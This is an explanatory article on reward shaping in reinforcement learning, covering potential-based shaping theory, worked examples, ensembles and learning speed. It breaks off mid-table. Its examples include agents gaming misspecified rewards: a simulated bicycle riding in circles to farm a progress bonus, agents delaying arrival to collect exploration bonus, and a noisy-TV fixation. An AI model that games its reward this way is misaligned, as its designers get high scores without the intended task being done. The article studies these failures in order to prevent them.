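# Combining several reward-shaping signals in reinforcement learning: ensembles, multi-objectivisation and misspecified shaping

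## What is reward shaping, and why use more than one signal?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the *agent*) learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Reward shaping adds extra reward to the reward that defines the task, so that the agent gets useful feedback sooner and learns faster. Designers often have several candidate signals, such as rules of thumb, advice from a person, recorded demonstrations or reward code from a language model. Using them together can help more than using any one alone, but the designer then has to deal with signals that conflict or are wrong.

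### How an agent learns from reward

At each step the agent observes a *state* (for a car, its position and speed) and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*. Its *return* is the sum of rewards over time, with each reward multiplied by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward of 1 received a hundred steps later adds about 0.37 to the return. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

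Many of the methods for combining signals work through *Q-values*. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. An agent that knew the Q-values of the optimal policy would only have to pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, estimates them from experience. After a step from state s to state s′ that pays reward r, it makes the update

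Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in s′. The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a fresher one, which consists of the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap each update closes. Since the formula uses the best next action whatever the agent actually does next, Q-learning can estimate the optimal policy while the agent behaves in some other way, even at random. This is *off-policy learning*, and it allows several learners to share a single stream of experience.

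The formula also shows why learning is slow with a *sparse* reward, one that is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a corridor is twenty steps long, with a reward of 1 at the far end and nothing elsewhere, and every Q-value starts at zero. An agent that wanders at random from the closed end needs about 400 moves, on average, to reach the reward for the first time. Until then, every update leaves the Q-values at zero. When the agent first reaches the reward, only the last step gains value, and that value spreads a little further back along the corridor on each later trip. Refinements of the algorithm speed up this spreading, but only after the agent has reached the reward once.

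A nonzero reward can also be uninformative. In *mountain car*, a standard test problem, a car starts at rest near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a goal on the hill to its right. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2014) uses a version in which the main reward is −1 on every step until the car arrives or 2,000 steps have passed. Because every action earns the same reward, the agent can't tell from it which actions are better before the first arrival.

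Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes other problems with rewards. A delayed reward is hard to trace to the actions that earned it, and a coarse reward scores a whole attempt without identifying which steps were good. The main reward may also be only a proxy for what people want. Faster learning does not solve this last problem, because the agent would still be learning the wrong objective.

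### What shaping adds

If R is the main reward and F the shaping signal, the agent trains on

R′ = R + F

In the definition Bahrpeyma uses, the agent learns from R + F, but its performance is measured by R alone. In the corridor, F might add 0.05 for each step towards the far end and subtract 0.05 for each step back, so the first move already shifts a Q-value in the right direction. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe this as shortening the *reward horizon*, a measure they take from Laud and DeJong that counts the decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback.

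Many signals in this literature are *potential-based*, meaning that the designer scores every state by how promising it is and adds changes in that score to the agent's reward. This form of shaping does not change which policy is best.

Shaping adds to the reward R rather than replacing it. A designer who discards R and trains on a learned or generated substitute is no longer shaping in Bahrpeyma's sense, and the standard shaping guarantees do not automatically carry over. Shaping is older than reinforcement learning as a field. Bahrpeyma traces it from B. F. Skinner's work on operant conditioning in the 1930s, through Dorigo and Colombetti's behaviour training for physical robots in the 1990s, to today's R + F formulation.

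### Where shaping signals come from

The oldest source of shaping signals is a designer's rule of thumb. In *Combining Multiple Correlated Reward and Shaping Signals by Measuring Confidence*, Brys, Nowé and colleagues (2014) used a game in which two predators chase one prey across a 20-by-20 grid. Both predators get a reward of 1 when either catches the prey and 0 otherwise, and the prey runs away on four-fifths of its moves. The researchers wrote down three rules of thumb for the predators: get closer to the prey, approach it from opposite sides, and keep away from the other predator. Each is easy to compute from the positions on the grid. The first and third partly conflict, since two predators that both close in on the prey end up close together.

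People can also supply the signal live. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 adults with no training in the method watched an agent play three games, including a treasure hunt in a maze, and hovered a mouse over a window to show how well they thought it was doing. The system turned the mouse position into a reward for each time step and added it to the game's own sparse reward. Meanwhile, a neural network learned to imitate each person's feedback so that it could take over once the person stopped. In the two harder games, ten minutes of human feedback raised the agent's success rate by up to 30 percent over the same algorithm without it. In a simple bowling game, the feedback made little difference.

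Recorded demonstrations are a third source. In *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often needs a prohibitive number of samples, and use the behaviour of a "supposed expert" to guide it. Such a signal might give the agent a little extra reward when it acts as the demonstrator did in a similar situation. The supposed expert may be mediocre, and an agent that merely copies it will stay mediocre too, but the main reward gives the agent a way to find out that the demonstrator was wrong.

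The newest source is a language model that writes the reward as code. According to *R^2E* (2026), itself a method of this type, the early systems L2R and Text2Reward relied on templates for each task and on human feedback, and Eureka then automated the whole cycle of writing a reward, training on it and revising it. *EvoNav* (2026) applies the approach to robot navigation. It starts from a Python function with a large bonus for reaching the goal, a penalty for collisions and a shaping term such as the negative distance to the goal, and the language model then proposes variants. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model only to score how close a state is to the goal. By Bahrpeyma's definition, generated code is shaping only when the main reward stays in place beside it. In practice this can be hard to determine, because a single generated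 function may contain both the task's success bonus and the hints.

### Why one signal is seldom enough

Height and speed are both sensible signals for the underpowered car, because the goal is near the top of a hill and the car needs speed to get there. In potential-based form, each signal rewards an increase and penalises a decrease. The car slows down as it climbs and speeds up as it rolls back down, so the height signal rewards the climb and penalises the descent, while the speed signal does the opposite. A successful run needs both phases, because the descent gives the car momentum for the final climb, so each signal penalises part of the correct behaviour.

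Harutyunyan and colleagues measured how such signals perform one at a time, adding a third, position, which rewards movement to the right. All the learners learned from the same experience, generated by a car driven at random, and the experimenters paused every five episodes to test each one. The figures below are average steps per trial over 1,000 runs of 100 episodes, so lower is better.

| Shaping signal | First fifth of training | Last fifth of training |
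|---|---|---|
| None | 819 | 193 |
| Position | 347 | 295 |
| Height | 620 | 190 |
| Speed | 182 | 150 |

Position is a flawed shaping signal because the car has to move away from the goal before it can reach it, and the experimenters chose it knowing this. Early on, it still cuts the time by more than half, but by the end the learner takes about a hundred more steps than it would with no shaping. Height helps less at the start but does no harm later. A designer would want to use position for the first episodes and height for the rest, which isn't possible with only one signal.

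Height and speed complement each other physically, but speed alone beat height at both stages, so a designer who had known to pick speed would have done well with one signal. Before running the experiment, however, the designer has no obvious reason to prefer speed, and testing every candidate uses up the experience that shaping was supposed to save. The case for several signals is partly that they cover different parts of a task and partly that the designer doesn't know in advance which one will work.

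A result for one learning algorithm also may not hold for another. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) reports mountain-car runs with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, in episodes of at most 200 steps. Shaping with a potential equal to the car's displacement, which gives much the same hint as position, preserved the optimal policy but did not help learning.

Even the right signal can fail at the wrong *scale*, meaning its size relative to the main reward. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015), in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, treat choosing the scale as a separate problem from choosing the signal. If the scale is too small, the signal makes no difference; if it is too large, the signal outweighs the main reward and distracts the learner. They ran the height signal at five reasonable scales between 20 and 100, and the learning curves differed dramatically. A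 designer with three signals and five scales already has fifteen combinations to test.

The need for more than one signal is easiest to see in tasks that change partway through. Zhang and colleagues used a hand-built reward for the maze games as a benchmark for their human trainers. It rewarded the agent for exploring while the target was out of sight, because distance cannot guide an agent that cannot see where it is going. Once the target came into view, more exploration would waste time, so it rewarded the agent for getting closer instead.

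### Combining signals, and the harm they can do

The simplest way to combine signals is to add them, usually with a weight on each. Zhang and colleagues add human feedback to the game reward this way, and point out that any standard algorithm can then learn from the total. *MLREF* (2026) builds its reward functions as weighted sums of modules that a language model has written. But a sum can hide the signals that went into it. Harutyunyan and colleagues warn that signals may "cancel out" in some situations, as they can when the coasting car gains height while losing speed. If the weights matched the physics, the sum would track the car's total energy, which would be an excellent thing to reward because only the engine can raise it. With other weights, one signal dominates the other, and the designer rarely has physics to guide the choice of weights.

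A *shaping ensemble* trains a separate learner for each signal instead of adding the signals together. All the learners use the same experience, and the ensemble combines their preferences only when it chooses an action. In their 2015 experiments, Harutyunyan and colleagues combined these preferences by voting. The votes are based on each learner's ranking of the actions rather than its raw Q-values, so a signal with large numbers gets no extra influence.

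The remaining approach is to choose among the signals, or reweight them, based on the results of training so far. In the pursuit game, Brys and colleagues keep a separate set of Q-values for each signal and, in each state, act on the set that most clearly separates good actions from bad. *RF-Agent* (2026) makes changes less often. After a training run, it prompts a language model to revise the reward code or its weights to raise a separate task score.

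Shaping signals can do two kinds of harm, however a designer combines them. The first is to slow learning. After 100 episodes, the learner that used the position signal was still behind the learner with no shaping. Because the position signal is potential-based, in theory that learner would reach the same best policy as the others with more experience.

Combining signals does not fix a signal that changes which policy is best. This can happen with *misspecified shaping*, where the extra reward is given for something other than progress on the main reward. Bahrpeyma recounts the classic case, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent in 1998 to ride a simulated bicycle, with a bonus for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly without reaching the goal. That failure prompted Ng, Harada and Russell to work out, a year later, which shaping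 signals are safe to add.

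## Which shaping signals leave the best policy unchanged?

The bicycle agent had to learn to balance before it could ride in circles. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish magazine article, describes this first half of the task. At each time step the agent chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean, and its only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. It fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

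Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, then gave the agent a goal to ride to. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for progress towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Circling was a good policy under this reward because roughly half of each lap led towards the goal and earned the bonus, while the other half brought no penalty.

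The natural fix is to penalise the agent for moving away. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out how large the penalty must be.

### The theorem

Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and on each move from s to s′ pay the agent

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The first half of the theorem is that every policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. Φ can be any function of the state. To see why, add up the shaping rewards over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each as the return does:

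[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes out of the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels its partner in the third, and the sum folds up like a telescope. After T steps only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, and the first term vanishes as long as the potentials stay within some bound. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did afterwards. Writing Q′ for the Q-values with shaping and Q for those without,

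Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The value of every action in a state falls by the same amount, so the best action does not change. Klassen points out that the identity holds for any policy, not just an optimal one, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

The cancellation applies to the discounted total, so a single step can still reward an agent for doing nothing. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal and γ is 0.9. An agent that stands still ten cells away receives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 on every step, for a discounted total of 10 over an endless run. An agent that walks to the goal also receives 10 in discounted shaping reward, plus the reward for reaching the goal. Bahrpeyma therefore warns against the common claim that going round in a cycle earns no shaping reward. It can earn some, but no more in total than any other behaviour from the same starting state.

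A sum of potential-based signals, each with a fixed weight, is also potential-based, and its potential is the weighted sum of the individual potentials. Potential-based signals for height, speed and position can therefore all be added to the mountain-car reward without changing which policy is best, even if the combination guides learning poorly. Adding a signal that isn't potential-based removes this guarantee for the whole sum.

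### A worked example

An agent starts in cell A. It can move back and forth between A and a neighbouring cell B, and from B it can step into a goal G. Entering G gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is to go straight to G, which gives a discounted return of 0.9 × 10 = 9 from A.

Now add a bonus b for every move from A to B, with no charge for the way back. Going straight earns b at once and then the goal, so it is worth b + 9. Shuttling between A and B forever earns b on every second step:

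b + 0.81b + 0.81²b + … = b / (1 − 0.81) = b / 0.19

Looping gives a higher return than going straight once b exceeds about 2.11, so a perfect learner heads for the goal when b = 2 but never reaches it when b = 2.5.

Suppose a potential of 3 at B and 0 at A and G replaces the bonus. Moving from A to B now adds 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 to the reward, which would be enough to cause looping if it were a plain bonus. But moving back adds 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 one step later, which discounts to −2.7, so the agent gains nothing by looping. On the direct route, the agent gets 2.7 for reaching B and 10 − 3 = 7 for entering G. The discounted return is 2.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 9, the same as without shaping.

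The factor γ in the formula is easy to forget, but omitting it can change the best policy. Suppose the agent gains c for entering B and loses c for leaving it. After discounting, each lap nets c − 0.9c = 0.1c, so looping becomes the best policy once c exceeds about 21.1, ten times the threshold with the one-way bonus.

### The end of an episode

The derivation assumed a task that never ends. If the episode stops after N steps, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. The remedy is to count the potential as zero at the last step of every episode, whatever state the agent is in. Setting Φ(G) = 0 did this in the example. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, credit the remedy to Grześ (2017).

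Shaping of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) can still change the best policy if the potential at the goal is not zero. Let Φ(A) = −20, Φ(B) = −18 and Φ(G) = −20. Moving from A to B then gives a bonus of 0.9 × (−18) + 20 = 3.8, while moving from B to either A or G gives 0.9 × (−20) + 18 = 0. This is again the one-way bonus, and it is large enough to make looping the best policy. If Φ(G) were 0, the agent would receive another 18 on entering G, and the direct route would win by 9, as it does without shaping.

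A potential function learned from data does not automatically equal zero at the end of an episode. Bahrpeyma notes that the programmer has to impose this condition explicitly.

### What the necessity half claims

The other half of the theorem concerns signals that do not have the potential-based form. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on choosing features for machine learning, restates it in full: if no Φ produces the signal F, then there exist some main reward and some transition function (the rule for which state follows an action) such that no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original one. Such a signal may still be harmless in the task at hand, since many are safe for some transition dynamics, though no other form is safe for all. Ng and colleagues attach the same condition in their abstract, where they write that other transformations may give suboptimal policies "unless further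 assumptions are made" about the task.

In the three-cell task, a bonus of 1 for moving from A to B leaves the best policy unchanged, even though no potential that is zero at G can produce it. The direct route stays best because the bonus is below 2.11. If the reward at G were 4 instead of 10, the same bonus would change the best policy, since looping would return about 5.3 and going straight 4.6. It would also change the best policy if the reward stayed at 10 but the door from B to G opened on only one attempt in twenty. A potential-based signal doesn't have to be checked against the task's rewards and dynamics, which matters because designers who use reinforcement learning often don't know the dynamics in advance.

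### Shaping as a starting estimate

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping does the same thing to a Q-learner as a different set of starting values. Take two learners that see the same experience. One starts from Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward. The other starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the main reward r. After a step from s to s′, the shaped learner corrects its estimate in proportion to

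r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

As long as the other learner's table is higher by exactly Φ in every state, its correction is in proportion to

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

and these are the same quantity. Both tables change by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at Φ(s) throughout training. That gap is the same for every action in a state. The two learners therefore behave identically whenever the agent's choice depends only on the differences between Q-values. That covers picking the best action, picking it with occasional random moves, and the common softmax rule, which makes better actions more probable.

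In the example, a potential of 3 at B is an initial guess that B is worth 3, which experience later overwrites. Correcting a bad guess can take a long time, which explains how the position signal in mountain car could still be adding a hundred steps to each trial after 100 episodes without changing which policy is best.

The equivalence gives another reason for the terminal condition. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes, Q-values at terminal states have to be zero. The agent never acts in a terminal state, so no update would correct a wrong initial value there.

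For tasks with a finite set of states, Wiewiora advised using the potentials as the initial Q-values in the table instead of shaping the reward. He left continuous states for later work. Shaping has remained useful in practice because, as *BAMDP Shaping* notes, it can be difficult to program prior knowledge into a neural network before it starts learning. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that shaping and initialisation are also equivalent for neural networks, or for agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of the Q-values.

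A potential can also depend on the action, written Φ(s, a). Shaping then shifts the Q-values by a different amount for each action, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to them when it chooses an action, as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer who wants the position signal for the first episodes and the height signal for the rest needs a potential that changes. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe if the shaping reward at step t is

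F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where Φₜ is the potential in force at step t. The agent then gets credit for a state on arrival and pays back the same number on departure, and the sum telescopes as before. If it enters B while Φ(B) is 3, it has to pay back 3 on leaving, even if the designer has lowered Φ(B) to 1 in between. The potentials must stay within bounds in an endless task, and the terminal condition still applies in one with episodes.

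This result applies to combined signals because changing the weights on several potentials during training changes the combined potential. It also extends to tasks with several learners, such as the two predators in the pursuit game. According to Forbes and colleagues, the shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of these tasks, which are the combinations of policies in which no agent could gain by changing only its own policy. They add that Wiewiora's method cannot turn a changing potential into a set of starting values.

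The proof can fail when an algorithm stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly, because the potential may have changed since those steps were stored. Suppose Φ(B) was 3 when the agent moved between A and B, and has since risen to 6. If the program updates the arrival term of each stored step but keeps the old departure term, entering B adds 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 to the reward, while leaving it subtracts only 3, or 2.7 after discounting. Each loop then adds 5.4 − 2.7 = 2.7, above the 2.11 threshold, so the learner trains on data in which looping is best.

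The program can avoid this by recomputing both terms with the current potential. Entering B then adds 5.4 to the reward, leaving it subtracts 6, and the discounted total for the lap is zero. At any one moment this is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential, so the optimal policy does not change. But the correct Q-values shift each time the potential changes, and as Bahrpeyma points out, the theorem does not cover how a learner handles those shifts.

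Bahrpeyma also distinguishes potentials that follow a schedule from potentials that depend on the learner itself, for instance on its current value estimates. In the second case, Bahrpeyma argues, the guarantee holds only for an enlarged problem whose states include those estimates, not for the original task. Many schemes that adapt the shaping to the agent's progress use potentials of this second kind.

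### Potentials over what the agent knows

Exploration bonuses are hard to fit into the 1999 theorem. They reward the agent for reaching states that are new or hard to predict, so their size depends on everything the agent has seen, not just the latest step. They can also fail in practice. Forbes and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent with a bonus for unpredictability became fixated on a screen of flashing random images, a failure known as the noisy TV problem.

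*BAMDP Shaping* defines the potential φ(h) over the agent's knowledge, represented by the whole history h of states, actions and rewards. Each step adds γφ(new history) − φ(old history) to the reward. A simple choice of φ is the number of different states the agent has visited since training began.

For ordinary reinforcement learning, the paper proves a result for potentials that never fall and have an upper limit. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, and after that no behaviour can gain much from it. In Bahrpeyma's summary, for any margin ε there is a point in training after which the shaped policy's main-reward return is within ε of the best possible. This guarantee is weaker than exact invariance, and the theorem does not specify how much training is needed to reach that point.

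The exact result is for *meta-reinforcement learning*, where training produces a learning algorithm suited to a whole family of tasks. In that setting, shaping leaves the best learning algorithm unchanged if and only if it is based on a potential over histories.

### Bonuses that the agent pays back

Forbes and colleagues took a different route in 2024 with *generalized reward matching*, which in effect turns each bonus into a loan. The agent receives its bonus Fₜ as usual, and the program subtracts it again later, enlarged by a factor of 1/γ for every step of delay so that the two cancel after discounting:

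F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ Fᵢ mₜ,ᵢ

The sum runs over all steps i up to t, and mₜ,ᵢ is the share of bonus i that is subtracted at step t. The best policy is unchanged if every bonus is fully subtracted by the end of the episode, no part of a bonus is subtracted before the agent receives it, and no bonus depends on the agent's future actions. The paper proves that these are exactly the signals that preserve the optimal policies and have a potential-based form, where the potential may depend on the whole history. This class is wider than the one Ng and colleagues described.

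The researchers tested it in a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for each cell shrank with every visit in an episode but never reached zero, so an agent could collect more reward by delaying its arrival at the goal. At the setting where delaying added the most reward, agents without a bonus hardly ever reached the goal in 10 million steps of training. Agents with the unmodified bonus learned to reach it but took 62 steps per episode at the end of training. When each bonus was subtracted ten steps after the agent received it, agents took 38 steps.

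When repayment waited until the end of the episode, agents took 51 steps if the program first subtracted the average bonus, and failed to learn the task if it did not. The same proof covers all these repayment schemes. It establishes which policy is optimal, but not whether a learner will find it in the time available.

### Correcting the bonus directly

A method can preserve the best policy without using potentials. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the condition that the best actions under the main reward are also the best under the total. Potential-based methods meet this condition by making the total shaping return the same for every action. This is stricter than necessary, since a good action can collect more bonus than a bad one without changing which actions are best. The paper proves that every non-trivial task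 has shaping signals that preserve the best policy but that no potential can express.

Their method, ADOPS, keeps separate estimates of future main reward and future bonus. For each action it computes how far the combined value exceeds the combined value of carrying on with the current policy:

excess = [Q_E + F + γV_I(s′)] − [V_E + V_I]

V is the expected return from a state under the current policy, E marks the main reward and I marks the bonus. If the action is worse than the current policy under the main reward alone, but the excess is zero or positive, ADOPS cuts the bonus until the excess is just below zero. If the action is at least as good as the current policy under the main reward, but the excess is negative, ADOPS raises the bonus to bring the excess up to zero. Otherwise it leaves the bonus unchanged.

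The proof uses true values, which a working agent can only estimate. It also assumes that training never settles on a policy when switching one action in one state would be better under any mixture of the two versions. Forbes and colleagues consider this reasonable for any competent algorithm, but the 1999 theorem needed no such assumption about the learner.

The comparison used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with such rare rewards that agents depend on an exploration bonus. Subtracting the bonus at the end of an episode failed completely. The amount subtracted grows by a factor of 1/γ for each step of delay, so with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a bonus of 1 from a thousand steps earlier becomes a penalty of about 23,000. Subtracting the bonus after one step worked better, but the agents still scored lower than those with the uncorrected bonus. Another method, which fades the bonus to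 zero by halfway through training, did well at first, but its score dropped sharply as the bonus faded and never recovered.

All three versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than the uncorrected bonus, and clearly higher than the earlier optimality-preserving methods. The paper reports a statistically significant gain over the uncorrected bonus only for the best version (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each). This version phases the correction in gradually because the value estimates are poor early in training. Its agents therefore start with the uncorrected bonus, and the optimality guarantee applies only once the correction reaches full strength.

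## When does shaping speed learning, and when does it slow it?

Policy invariance means that shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it doesn't limit how long a learner takes to find one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which applies the 1999 theorem to potentials from a language model, warns that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow by directing exploration away from the useful parts of a task. Researchers have several partial explanations of what makes a potential helpful.

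### The ideal potential

Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using the optimal value function V\* as the potential. V\*(s) is the return the best policy can expect from state s. In the three-cell task, where entering G pays 10 and γ is 0.9, V\* is 9 at A, 10 at B and 0 at G. With Φ = V\*, the total reward for each move, main reward included, becomes

- A to B: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0
- B to G: 10 + 0 − 10 = 0
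- B to A: 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9

Every correct move earns exactly zero and every mistake earns less, so the agent can in principle judge a move from its immediate reward.

Anyone who knows V\* has already solved the task, so designers have to use approximations, and some errors matter more than others. Adding the same amount to V\* everywhere doesn't change how states compare, but a potential that rises where V\* falls sends the agent the wrong way, as the position signal in mountain car does at the start of a run. *SUAF* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for its own method, which estimates how much better each action is than the policy's average. In that method, the harm from an imperfect potential depends on the part of its error that affects comparisons between actions, so testing how accurately the potential predicts returns is not enough.

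### The wait for useful feedback

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain shaping as shortening the reward horizon. They define a task as having reward horizon H if looking H steps ahead is enough to find the best first action from any state on the optimal route. The best option must also stand out enough from the noise for the agent to detect it in a reasonable number of tries.

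One analysis covers a simple algorithm that tries every possible plan of H steps from a state, fixes the best first action and moves on. With two actions and no randomness, there are 2ᴴ plans, which is 1,024 for a horizon of 10 and 8 for a horizon of 3. Learning time therefore grows exponentially with the horizon. It also depends on the number of states in the *critical region*, meaning the states that a near-optimal agent is likely to visit, but not on the total number of states.

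They then tested the idea on ordinary Q-learning, using a simulated two-legged walker that takes about 30 actions per episode. They took a shaping signal they knew worked well and changed only its timing, giving it after every action or giving the average after every 5 or 15 actions. The table shows the number of episodes before the walker averaged 11 metres.

| Shaping reward paid | Episodes needed |
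|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

Immediate feedback helps only if it is accurate. A misleading signal given on every step does not shorten the reward horizon, because the agent still can't use it to identify the best action.

Delayed reward does not always make a task hard. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) considers a task that rewards each correct action, but only at the end of the episode. If an agent tries each first action many times and plays randomly afterwards, the better first action will still have a higher average return. A task is hard when only one exact sequence of actions is rewarded, because random play almost never finds it. The paper's *effective horizon* measures how much of this trial and error a task requires.

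The researchers built 77 shaped versions of 33 gridworld tasks and compared the predicted change in training time with the actual change. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, a version of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network. Correlations of that size leave much of the effect unexplained, although the researchers call the predictions accurate. An older measure, which ignores rewards beyond a fixed window, had a higher correlation for DQN (0.70) and a lower one for PPO (0.20), so the benefit of a shaping signal seems to depend partly on the learning algorithm.

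Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, recommend rewards that widen the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the alternatives. Potential-based shaping shifts all the true Q-values in a state by the same amount, so it can't widen this gap. It can only make the gap visible after fewer steps.

### Ruling out parts of the task

A good estimate of V\* can also spare the agent from exploring places that can't contain the best route. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, prove a result about this saving. The designer supplies an estimate Ṽ, and the proof assumes that for some number β of at least 1,

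V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state s

This makes βṼ a ceiling on what each state can be worth. Suppose the right-hand path from a crossroads is worth 1 and Ṽ is 0.4 in the first cell on the left. With β = 1.5, nothing beyond that cell can be worth more than 0.6. After enough visits to confirm where the left turn leads, the agent can ignore the whole left side. If the estimate were so unreliable that β had to be 3, the ceiling would be 1.2, which is above 1, so the agent couldn't rule out the left side.

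Their algorithm extends UCBVI, an exploration method that gives a bonus to actions the agent has rarely tried. The extended version uses Ṽ to set the size of the bonus and caps the value estimates at βṼ. The main term in their bound on lost reward then grows with the square root of the number of states that the cap does not rule out, rather than the number of all states in the task.

The proof assumes a finite table of states, a known reward function with rewards between 0 and 1, and states that can each occur at only one time step. The algorithm also never adds Ṽ to the reward. The result therefore shows that prior knowledge about values can reduce the exploration needed, but not that adding a potential-based signal to PPO or DQN will do so.

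In maze simulations, the gain was largest when the agent started in the middle of a double corridor with the goal at one end, because half the maze was irrelevant. The gain was smaller in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Very loose upper bounds slowed learning, especially in mazes with few routes to the goal. The researchers made their estimates by distorting the true V\*, which a designer would not have.

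### Planning over fewer steps

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argue that potential-based shaping wastes part of what a good potential offers. Even if the potential contains all the long-term information, the learner still plans with the full discount factor. Their method takes a guess h(s) at the value of each state and changes both the reward and the discount:

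r̃ = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) and γ̃ = λγ

If the next state is random, r̃ uses the average of h(s′). The agent solves the original task when λ = 1, while at λ = 0 it looks only one step ahead and uses h as its estimate of the return after that. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the new discount factor is about 0.94, which shortens the effective horizon from roughly 100 steps to 17.

The price is *bias*. Unlike potential-based shaping, this change can alter which policy is best, because the agent now trusts h in place of part of the real future. Cheng and colleagues prove that the final policy's shortfall is the sum of this bias and a second term, the learner's failure to solve the reshaped task. Lowering λ makes the second term easier to reduce, because returns over fewer steps vary less and the agent needs fewer samples. But it also increases the possible bias. If h is within ε of V\* everywhere, apart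 from a constant, the bias is at most

[(1 − λγ) / (1 − γ)]² ε

which is about 35ε in the example above. The method therefore raises λ towards 1 as training proceeds.

A ten-cell chain illustrates which guesses for h are useful. To do well, the agent must accept a small penalty on the way to better rewards. One guess was the values of a policy that moves at random, and the other was the values of a short-sighted policy that avoids the penalty. The random policy earns less than the short-sighted one from the starting cell, but its values rise in the same direction as V\*. With the random policy's values, the agent found the best policy at λ = 0.5, while the short-sighted policy's values misled it.

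Cheng and colleagues also prefer guessing h too low to guessing it too high, because an inflated h attracts the agent to states with little real reward. Wiewiora cites the opposite advice for starting Q-values. In goal-seeking tasks, starting too low can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the size of the task, whereas starting too high keeps it polynomial in deterministic tasks. The advice differs because experience overwrites a starting value, but h stays in the reward until λ rises.

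In tests on simulated robots, the method usually sped up SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous control, while potential-based shaping alone made SAC worse. On a hopping robot, the best λ was about 0.95, and performance dropped above 0.98. This suggests that part of the gain came from the shorter horizon.

### How a wrong potential delays learning

Wiewiora's equivalence makes it easy to calculate how much a wrong potential slows learning. Suppose an agent in a start cell S can go left to a dead end L or right to R. From L it can only go back to S, and from R it can only step into a goal that gives a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, going right from S is worth 9 and going left is worth 7.29, since the agent can still turn round.

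Now L has a potential of 20 and every other cell has a potential of 0. This is the same as starting the Q-value for the single move out of L at 20 and all other Q-values at 0. The learning rate is 0.5, and each round updates all four moves once, using the values from the round before.

| Round | Right | Left, no shaping | Left, wrong potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0 | 9.0 |
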